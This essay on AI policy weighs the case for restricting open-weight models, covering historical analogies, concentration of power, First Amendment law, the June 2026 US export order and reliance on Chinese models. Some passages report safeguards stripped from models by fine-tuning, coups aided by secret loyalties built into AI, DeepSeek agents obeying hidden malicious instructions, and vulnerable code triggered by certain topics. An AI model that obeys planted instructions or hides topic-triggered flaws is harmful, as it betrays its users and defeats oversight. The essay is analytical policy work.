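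Nobody can read a model's weights in this way. Outsiders can test the model and fine-tune it, but without the training data they often can't trace a fault to its cause, and they can't rebuild the model on a different design. Nobel and colleagues concluded that no outsider could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. They may have underestimated what further training can achieve, since Moonshot made the much stronger K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. But Moonshot had its own data and methods.

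The comparison works fairly well for competition, because a start-up can build a product on an open model without training its own. It also works for finding faults, since thousands of people can test a public model and publish what they discover. Nobel and colleagues accept both benefits.

Updates work badly for repairing faults that make an open-weight model easier to misuse. People who ignore a security update for their operating system put their own computers at risk, so they have a reason to install it. A correction that stops a model from writing attacks protects other people, so an attacker has a reason to keep the old version. Nobel and colleagues suggest that withholding the training data may limit misuse, because the model is then harder to develop further. If so, the missing data makes open-weight models somewhat safer than fully open ones, but also less useful than open-source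 software.

### Encryption controls

In the early 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Companies could generally sell abroad only versions with short keys, usually 40 bits. An attacker can break a 40-bit key by trying all 2^40 possibilities, about 1.1 trillion. In 1997 a graduate student with a network of university computers broke one in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possibilities, far too many to try.

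The controls failed to keep strong encryption in the United States. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Programmers in other countries could write equally strong software from published mathematics, and the government relaxed most of the controls in 2000. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the weak encryption once made for export, and that attackers could force them to use it.

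Opponents of restriction draw two lessons from this. The first is that export controls achieve little once foreigners have the technology. That lesson applies only partly to AI models. Foreign programmers could match American encryption almost at once, but in 2026 open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by several months.

The second lesson, that wide access makes everyone safer, applies much less well to AI models. Good encryption protects its users even when their enemies have the same program, but a capable AI model protects a hospital only after somebody has used it to find flaws in the hospital's software and then fixed them. A model can also help commit a crime, whereas encryption harms the public mainly by hiding criminals' messages from the police.

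The weakened export versions do have a parallel in AI. A government that forces legitimate users onto weaker tools may leave them exposed to attackers with better ones. In 2026, for example, the safeguards on leading closed models stopped Hugging Face from using them to investigate a break-in.

### Nuclear materials

Supporters of restriction sometimes compare powerful models to nuclear weapons. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023) objects that such comparisons mostly frighten people. It instead compares an open model to a book of instructions for setting up a life-sciences laboratory, which a few readers might misuse but nobody should ban. That comparison has the same weakness as LeCun's, because a book can't answer questions or do any of the work. But Open Future is right that the nuclear comparison fits models poorly.

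Nuclear controls work because the essential materials are scarce. A country needs large, expensive plants to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, and inspectors can measure how much material those plants make. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough to make a bomb. Information is much harder to control. In an American experiment in the 1960s, three young physicists with no experience of weapons produced a credible bomb design from public sources, though they could not have built the bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium.

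Published weights have none of this scarcity. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would fit on a single large hard drive, and copying them leaves the original intact, so inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy. The comparison works a little better before release, when a developer can guard its weights as a laboratory guards its uranium. Even then, a thief could copy the weights without removing anything, so the theft could go unnoticed.

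The chips that train models are much more like uranium than the weights are. A few companies make the most advanced chips, large data centres use enough electricity to be noticed, and nobody can copy a chip by downloading it. The nuclear comparison therefore supports controlling chips, as Amodei proposes, more than trying to control weights that are already public. The likeness is limited even for chips, because businesses use them in enormous numbers for harmless purposes and Chinese developers have built strong models with far fewer of them.

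### Published pathogen research

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of the teams' papers, because others might use them to start a pandemic. Supporters of publication answered that health agencies needed the results to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Officials considered giving the details only to approved scientists but found no practical way to do it. The board then supported publishing revised versions, and both papers came out in 2012.

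The argument for caution in that case was that nobody can withdraw a published method, and that vaccines take far longer to produce than a virus takes to spread. The first point applies fully to open models, but the second applies mainly in biology, because defence in computing is often faster.

The flu papers also differ from AI models in ways that don't all favour the same policy. The board's members could read both papers in full before they decided, but nobody can read everything a model has learned, so its developer has to rely on tests that may miss something. That makes it harder to be confident that a model is safe to release. However, it is easier to give selected people access to a model than to a scientific method. Officials could not arrange this for the flu papers, whereas the provider of a closed model can let approved biologists use it without handing over the weights, as an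 ordinary business arrangement.

Nobody is known to have used either flu paper in an attack. This is only slightly reassuring about AI, because few people had the skills to repeat the experiments, and a sufficiently capable model might enable more people to do so.

### What an analogy can establish

These comparisons help identify possibilities that people might otherwise overlook. The history of the press shows that powerful groups can use rules about public order to protect themselves, and the history of encryption shows that deliberately weakened products can remain a danger for decades. But none of them can show how likely such outcomes are with AI, or how large the effect would be.

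People tend to choose the comparison that fits what they already believe, such as books if they think of models as information or uranium if they think of them as weapons. Each choice depends on a factual question that researchers can investigate directly.

| Comparison | Question it depends on | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Do users still have to learn the skill themselves? | Largely yes in the laboratory with mid-2025 models; less so in hacking, where GLM-5.3 built complete attacks |
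| Open-source software | Do users adopt repairs that make misuse harder? | Some do the opposite and publish versions without safeguards |
| Encryption | Can people already get an equal model elsewhere? | Often, after a delay of roughly four to seven months for hacking in 2026 |
| Nuclear materials | Do users need something scarce? | The largest models need data-centre chips, but attackers can rent them |
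| Pathogen research | Is defence slower than attack? | Yes for vaccines and rarely patched equipment; often not for software that updates itself |

Dangers are easier to measure than long-term benefits. A tester can find out within weeks whether a model writes working attacks, but no test in 1460 could have predicted the growth that Dittmar found had occurred over the following century. A regulator who counted only what testers could measure at release would therefore tend to undervalue openness. LeCun's analogy is a reasonable warning against that mistake, but it can't show how large the benefits of open models will be, or whether those benefits depend on publishing the most dangerous models.

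## Concentration of power, enforcement and free speech

LeCun also argues for open weights because he does not want a few companies to control what everybody reads. This concern bears on the sixth premise of the argument for restriction, that the harm avoided outweighs what is lost. Within a country, restriction could concentrate power in the companies and officials who decide who gets full access to AI. Enforcing restriction might require the government to monitor people's computers, and in the United States it might conflict with the right to free speech.

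### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, gave a detailed version of the argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable ("frontier") AI models and suggested that governments might license them. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

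Howard argues that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee can let the public use a model only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff still have the full model and can fine-tune it, study how it works inside and use it to build better models, so their lead over everyone else grows.

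Howard argues that restricting full access to AI models gives those without it strong reasons to get it. He thought that any large company or government could train its own model for about $100 million. Some people would steal weights through bribery or blackmail, and others would seek powerful jobs at AI companies or the agencies that regulate them. To stop unlicensed training, governments would have to monitor personal computers too, because volunteers could pool them over the internet. Howard expects society to end up divided between those with full access, including criminals, and everyone else. He argues that such differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjection of whole societies.

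He says the argument matters mainly if AI becomes extremely powerful. If progress stalls, he expects the rules to be unnecessary and perhaps to shield some companies from competition, but he says "we can live with it".

| Step in the argument | Does it require extremely powerful AI? | Events since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules confine the public to narrow services | No | Mostly weakened: American and European rules have so far left room for open models |
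| People with full access pull further ahead | Yes | Weakened so far: open models remain only months behind |
| Others seek the weights by theft or influence | Partly, since a stronger model is a bigger prize | Partly supported: American companies accuse Chinese ones of illicit distillation |
| Enforcement requires surveillance of computing | No, but it depends on how much computing a dangerous model takes to train | Weakened so far: the strongest models still need large data centres |
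| The imbalance ends in violence or subjection | Yes | Untested |

Howard feared that the European Union's AI Act would in effect ban open models. The final Act, adopted in 2024, instead exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. In the United States, by contrast, MacCarthy (2026) complains in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open models. Companies have chosen to restrict some of their strongest models. In June 2026 the US government also temporarily blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, the decision LeCun criticised, but Fable 5 is a closed model.

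The evidence on the second step is harder to interpret. In July 2023, by Howard's account, the best open models matched second-tier commercial ones but not GPT-4. By 2026 they trailed the best closed models in hacking by roughly four to seven months, so insiders have not pulled away. However, developers were free to publish throughout that period, so the short lag can't show what would have happened under the rules Howard opposed. The lag is also measured only between released models, and companies may have better ones that they use only internally.

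Howard advised governments to wait, partly because two forecasters had put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. That advice looks weaker now that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks, but the same progress makes his warning about concentrated power more serious. Anyone who wants to restrict models because they may become extremely powerful also has to explain who will control the ones that remain closed.

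His own solution has a similar difficulty. He would give everyone the full model and trust most people to use it to create and protect. This works only where defenders can act in time, which is doubtful for an engineered virus. He would also make people liable for harmful uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and strengthen infrastructure that attackers might exploit. He argues that AI can't exploit a weak point it can't identify. That may be true, but defenders still have to repair the weak points they find. Liability also won't deter an attacker who doesn't expect to be caught.

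### How much surveillance enforcement needs

Howard quotes a paper by the AI policy researcher Yonadav Shavit on building monitoring into chips. Shavit accepts that enforcing rules on every device would mean policing people's personal computers, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard replies that control cannot work without such policing.

Whether he is right depends on how much computing a dangerous model takes to train. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. If a good gaming graphics card performs 50 trillion useful operations a second, it would take about 63,000 years to reach that threshold. A million cards would take 23 days, assuming slow home internet connections caused no delay. A government would probably notice a campaign with a million volunteers, so it could enforce a limit at this level by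 watching large data centres, without monitoring personal computers.

It is possible to train a model on chips connected over the internet, but models trained this way have been far behind the most advanced ones. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on about a hundred data-centre chips spread across three continents. That year Meta published a model about 40 times as large.

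This protection for personal computers may not last. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, it would drop to a thousandth of its original level in a little over six years. A thousand graphics cards could then do in 23 days what once took a million. A government that still wanted to stop everyone from training such a model would need something close to the surveillance Howard describes.

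A ban on publishing weights would need much less surveillance than a ban on possessing them, because publication is public and authorities would mainly have to watch developers and hosting sites. AI Frontiers warns that some proposals in Congress would criminalise even downloading open models. Enforcing such a law could mean inspecting people's internet traffic or hard drives, and it would do little good because serious attackers would hide their copies. Surveillance is therefore a strong objection to banning training or possession, but a much weaker one to stopping a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

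### Digital feudalism and regulatory capture

AI Frontiers describes a milder loss of independence that doesn't require extremely powerful AI. It warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to automate but can only rent their tools from a few companies. These customers can't inspect the model for hidden faults or fully adapt it to their needs, and they have to trust the provider's promises of privacy. A business that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone.

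Many people want to adapt models. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, 140,000 of Llama and 38,000 of models from the French company Mistral. But few everyday uses need a model that can build cyberattacks. A hospital that wants help with medical notes loses little if governments restrict only the most dangerous open models. A business loses more if its competitors can use a much better model, particularly if the rules keep open models permanently behind closed ones.

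The essay also concedes that permission to publish doesn't guarantee good open models. Training a frontier model takes immense capital and computing power, and the few companies that can afford it may give their models away only for a time. Meta, long the best-known American advocate of open models, had delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future models behind a paywall. No law had required this, so dependence on a few companies could grow even if open models were never restricted.

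Critics also suspect that companies asking for regulation are seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules or regulators to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported in July 2026 that both companies were warning policymakers about open weights and stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of them. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of claiming to oppose a ban while trying to forbid everything that makes open models good.

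White House adviser David Sacks argues that Dario Amodei of Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks compared the agency he expects to the American offices that issue driving licences, with models waiting in long queues for approval. Sacks considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

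Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with little revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. These exemptions would help a start-up, but the developer of a leading open model would be above the limit. That developer would also find some rules much harder to follow than a closed company would, because it can't monitor its users or cut them off. Rules can therefore unintentionally favour closed companies.

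Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public results and penalties that the state could seek in court. OpenAI endorsed a bill without those requirements. This counts against the claim that Anthropic supports regulation only to burden its rivals, since a company with that sole motive would have little reason to accept outside testing of its own models. However, a rich company can afford the tests more easily than a poorer one.

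Kahn points out that safety rules don't have to destroy competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food regulations, though large chains probably find them easier to follow. This is a fair reply to the claim that all regulation leads to monopoly, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, where so few companies can afford to compete that losing two or three would make a large difference.

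### Whether open weights share out power

Amodei also replies that open models only partly prevent concentration, because people still need computing power to run them. Suppose a model needs eight data-centre chips, as GLM-5.2 does. Once its weights are public, a university with 80 such chips can run ten copies, and a company with 100,000 can run 12,500. The university gains copies that nobody can alter or take away, which matters for research and privacy, but the company can still do 1,250 times as much work.

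Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that technology giants can also use openness to entrench their own power. Meta's use of open models to undercut its closed rivals may be an example.

Published weights are also available to people who abuse power. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. AI Frontiers accepts that closed providers can suspend such users. A government that can train its own strong models loses little if a foreign provider shuts it out, so open weights matter most to regimes and armed groups that can't train their own.

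In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider how a small group might use AI to seize power in a country. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems replaced enough of those people, a leader would no longer need their consent. The paper describes three dangers. Leaders might make AI systems loyal to them personally, insiders might build in secret loyalties, and a few people might have exclusive access to AI with superior abilities in fields such as strategy or hacking.

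Howard's argument is strongest on the danger of exclusive access, which capable open models would reduce. If everyone can download a model that is six months old, insiders can have only about a six-month lead. But the best models are already closed, so current open releases limit this lead but don't eliminate it. If AI progress became much faster, a six-month lead might be enough to seize power.

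Open weights help less against secret loyalties. Outsiders can examine an open model more closely, but nobody can read its weights and be sure that nothing is hidden there. A group planning a coup could also remove an open model's refusals, while the provider of a closed model might notice the plot. Davidson and his colleagues want several independent parties to have access to powerful systems, so that each can check the others. A legislature, courts and competing companies could have that access without the weights being released to the public.

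Governments can also regulate closed providers, for example by requiring independent audits or by making them serve competitors on fair terms, as telephone companies have had to do. This addresses much of the worry about private power, provided the regulator is independent, but it does little when the government itself is the threat. A government can give orders to a few providers much more easily than it can recover weights from thousands of computers, and this is probably the best political argument for good open models.

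Even modest duties can be challenged in court. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, arguing that it compels speech. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to Lawfare.

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. If a developer challenged a ban on publishing weights, a court would first ask whether publishing them counts as speech. If so, it would then ask whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it.

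In the best-known case, Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to publish either the program or a paper describing it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein. It held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It gave no opinion on object code, the form meant for machines. The court then withdrew its decision for a rehearing that never took place, so the decision has no legal force, although other courts still cite it.

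In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code even if most people can't read it, just as it protects musical scores, but did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. A year later, the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A court could therefore accept that model weights are speech and still uphold restrictions on releasing them.

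Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are not speech, because they mainly instruct machines. Even a skilled engineer can't understand billions of numbers by looking at them. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who says that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a law can restrict weights because of the dangerous abilities they enable, not because of any idea they express.

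Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. People may have a right to use a model, as they have a right to play a video game, though most can use a model without having its weights. Someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation, and a court would have to balance the government's interest against the protester's.

The opposing argument is that researchers do learn from weights by studying them with software. A recent ruling makes this more important because it requires a publisher claiming First Amendment protection for code to show that the use at issue is expressive. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to unlicensed people in the state. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment can cover code, but not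 purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. The company lost because it had not described its files in enough detail to show that their use was expressive.

Under that test, a university that published weights for other scientists to study would probably have a better claim than a company that published the same weights for customers to run. That result would be odd because attackers could download either copy.

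The test may not last, because Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the ruling. Defense Distributed argues that other appeals courts first accept that code is speech and only then consider what it does (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). By late September the Supreme Court had told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

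### Stopping publication in advance

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The closest precedent for dangerous technical information is from 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote it, said he had used only unclassified sources. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly barring the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

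About six months later, a newspaper published similar information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article. No appeals court ruled on the ban.

Both sides can cite the case. The judge's reasoning applies well to open weights, because a developer can't recall them and the harm could be enormous. But Morland's sources were already public, and the ban lasted only until someone else published. A court asked to stop an AI release would also have to consider how much the release would add to existing risk and how much delay a ban would achieve.

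Licensing raises a further problem because an official, not a judge, makes the first decision. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still classifies limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open models.

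In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. Such a system could be adopted before the courts settle the question, and would be more likely to survive if the Supreme Court later decided that weights are speech.

The Supreme Court required such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go promptly to court to defend any ban, and bear the burden of proof. Federal export controls have offered much less protection. According to an article from the University of Richmond, when Defense Distributed challenged them in an earlier case, a dissenting judge objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will, without meaningful court review.

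These protections would be useful even if weights turned out not to be speech, because they would limit the power of the licensing board that Howard feared. The voluntary American review scheme lacks even published rules. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had not released its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

The protections could also weaken a licensing system. If officials have to prove danger within a few weeks, they will have to approve models whose tests are inconclusive. They could reasonably ask for more time than a film censor gets. But a long delay can amount to a ban, since an open model that waits six months for approval may be out of date when it is released.

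## National independence and reliance on foreign models

A restriction on open models also affects people outside the country that imposes it. Most countries can't build a leading AI model, so they have to download one or rent access from a foreign company. Many governments now want AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to use and adapt AI without needing permission from a foreign company or government. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes how this has gone from a niche concern to a widely shared priority. If restricting open weights would reduce this independence, supporters of restriction have to count that as a loss when they defend the sixth premise, that the harm avoided outweighs what is lost.

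### What open weights supply

Governments use the word "sovereignty" for at least four aims, and open weights help with some of them much more than others.

| Aim | What open weights supply | What a country still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continued access | A copy that nobody can switch off | Chips and electricity to run it, and newer models later |
| Control of data | The option of keeping records on local machines | Computers that a foreign company does not control |
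| Adaptation to local language and law | The freedom to train the model further | Text in the language, and skilled engineers |
| Ability to train a model | A starting point | Far more computing power, data and expertise |

Adapting open-weight models has produced the clearest results so far. The newsletter consensusdrift, in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, counts six national projects, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral. A closed provider's fine-tuning service can do some of the same work, but the provider decides which changes to allow and when to retire the model.

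Control of data depends on who owns the computers as well as who has the weights. Under a 2018 law, US authorities can order American companies to hand over data stored abroad. A ministry that runs an open model on an American company's cloud therefore has less protection from such orders than one that runs it on its own computers.

CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, disputes that a country must own a model to keep access to it. In April it defined sovereignty as "continuity under crisis" and argued that American companies can offer more resilient services than domestic alternatives usually can. That may be true during a power failure or after a missile strike on a data centre, but not if the US government decides to cut off access. CNAS (2026) had observed in February that many countries were hedging against that possibility.

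### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June, after Amazon researchers identified a cybersecurity risk, the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Washington had previously controlled the chips used for AI, but this was the first time it had treated a frontier model itself as a controlled item, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*.

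The order covered every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

Allies received no special treatment. According to The Next Web (2026), organisations in Europe, including NATO, that had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing lost access without notice and were given no date for its return. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one.

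The government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for selected government organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the controls.

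European officials accepted that the models posed a problem but objected to how Washington had handled it. A European Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2026) that such models raise "serious cybersecurity concerns" but also offer benefits for defence. The Commission also said that measures of this kind must not discriminate. Newman (2026) reports in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* went further, describing the withdrawal as the "kill switch" made real.

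There was less agreement about what to do next. French leaders wanted their government to speed up its support for Mistral. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* describes a split among European researchers. Some wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. In June, though, only a commitment from the US government could have helped, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers by contract.

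Some American experts expected China to benefit. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan's prediction that much of the world would, "at least on the margin", prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models.

A company already running an open model on its own computers would have noticed no difference on 13 June, but it would have had a weaker model. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which came out that month, was several months behind the best closed models. That gap hardly matters for translation or customer service, but it matters much more for a security team, because Mythos 5 was useful to defenders partly because attackers had nothing as good. A company that began looking for an open model only after the order might have needed longer than the 19 days of the interruption to find chips, install the model and test it.

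The direct harm was also limited, since the order named only two models and customers could use older or competing ones. The order probably did more harm by showing that access could end overnight.

The case also supports restriction in one respect. Because Anthropic had kept the weights, it could withdraw the models, add safeguards and bring them back. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, nobody could have done this after the Amazon researchers found the risk. People who favor restriction for safety want to preserve this power to withdraw a model, but people abroad have good reason to object when one foreign government can use it without consulting or warning them.

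### Countries that can run models but not train them

Computing power is unevenly spread. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres where customers can rent computers. Thirty of those had regions with the graphics chips that AI uses. The United States and China had 49 such regions, and the other 28 countries had 52 between them. Well over 150 countries had no region with these chips.

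The researchers who made the count divide the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited mainly to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Performance is more concentrated than the regions are. The United States has about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI computing clusters, China has about 15%, and all other countries together have roughly 10%.

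A country might be able to run and adapt a model but not train one. For example, eight data-centre chips can run GLM-5.2. Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, and that training takes the usual rule-of-thumb figure of six operations per weight for each token of text.

| Task for eight chips | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a model with 70 billion weights, using 10 billion tokens in the national language | 4.2 × 10^21 | About 15 days |
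| Train a new model at the scale where EU law presumes high-impact abilities | 10^25 | About 99 years |

A university or ministry could afford the first task, but the second would require thousands of chips to finish in a reasonable time. With open weights, somebody else has already paid for the training. For this reason Gomes, who also argues that restriction makes use harder to observe, considers open weights one of the main ways for poorer countries to gain AI capacity.

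Cheaper AI won't necessarily close the gap. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years. But Gomes points out that these savings apply to using finished models, while the hardware for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. If the cheapest option is a foreign company's hosted service, a country may stop worrying about chips but become dependent on that company.

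Gomes expects countries without specialised chips to download smaller models that can run on ordinary servers. This weakens the conflict between sovereignty and safety, because a rule aimed only at models that can build cyberattacks or help make biological weapons would not restrict most small models. The conflict is stronger for countries that can run the largest models and want them for national defence. It will also grow if small models gain the abilities that only large ones have now.

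### Relying on Chinese releases

Open-weight models don't free a country from foreign suppliers if nearly all the good ones come from one foreign country. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically will only exchange one dependence for another.

An essay on Lawfare compares Chinese AI models to the telephone networks that Chinese companies built in Africa about 20 years ago. Cheap equipment got those companies into the market, and Ethiopia then needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain a stronger position. The essay argues that free model weights now play the same role, because they are useless without the technology around them.

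The comparison works well for a country that takes a whole package of Chinese chips, cloud services and technical support, but it is less convincing for one that takes only the weights. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, Hugging Face investigated its break-in with a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia, an American company, had compressed to run faster. Zhipu could not have stopped that investigation. More generally, *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that digital sovereignty depends on who controls software, not where it comes from.

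A model's origin does matter if its weights contain biases or security weaknesses left by the developer. In September 2025, CAISI downloaded several DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers. The models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested, so the bias was in the weights and not just in DeepSeek's website. Agents built on one of the DeepSeek models were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. This weakness endangers a ministry that uses the model, regardless of whether anyone else misuses it. In an August summary of CAISI's work, CNAS (2026) adds that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

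Some flaws are harder to notice because they appear only when a prompt mentions certain subjects. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

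Users of open-weight models can correct the faults they know about. Within about a month of R1's release, the American search company Perplexity had trained a version that answered questions the original avoided. Further training removes censorship for the same reason that it removes refusals. Further training is much less reliable against a fault nobody has found, because engineers don't know what to change. Closed models can have hidden faults too, and foreign governments have less opportunity to look for them. The findings about DeepSeek are therefore a strong reason to test Chinese models before using them in government or infrastructure, but a weaker reason to prefer a closed foreign model.

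### Whether the releases will continue

A country can keep using a model it has downloaded, but the model falls further behind the frontier until a better one is available to download. Although the country can train its copy further, it will depend on somebody else for the next large improvement.

China's government has sent mixed signals about how long it will let its companies offer open models to other countries. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, reports that in a July speech President Xi offered to help other countries develop AI, promote Chinese open-source models and train thousands of people across the developing world. But CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says that nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with a ban on public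 release as one option.

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API. If the final rules treat publishing weights as deployment abroad, foreign users could still use the affected models through Chinese companies' APIs but could no longer get their own copies. Their position would be similar to that of Anthropic's foreign customers in June, because another government could end their access. Their data would also pass through a Chinese company's service.

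Vivek Chilukuri discusses the consequences for other countries in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later that month. He interprets the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open weights, and addresses both foreign governments and companies. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is not currently closing off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can. If it did, the article argues, foreign start-ups and research institutions would suffer even more than China's own AI industry.

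Events since then fit the calmer interpretation, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. China also has its own reasons to keep its models open. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* describes open weights as part of a national strategy, partly a hedge against American controls on computing. But China will keep its models open only while doing so serves its interests.

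Other suppliers are no more certain. Consensusdrift warns that many national projects will need a new model to build on if Meta keeps its future frontier models closed. It describes Mistral as the closest thing to a frontier open-weight developer outside the United States and China. A country would be much safer with several independent suppliers than relying on a promise from any one of them.

### The case for American open models

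Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should become one of those suppliers. He accepts that open models are unusually risky, but expects that if American developers stopped releasing them, Chinese models would spread anyway, and some would be more dangerous than American ones. Closed American models could not replace open ones, because they often cost more and customers can't modify them or run them privately.

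Hedlin thinks the United States is well placed to find better ways of removing dangerous abilities and making safeguards harder to strip out. It could spread these methods through its own releases and share them with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks an American proposal for joint rules on open models would be more credible if the rules restricted American models too. Otherwise China could dismiss it as an attempt to damage a competitor.

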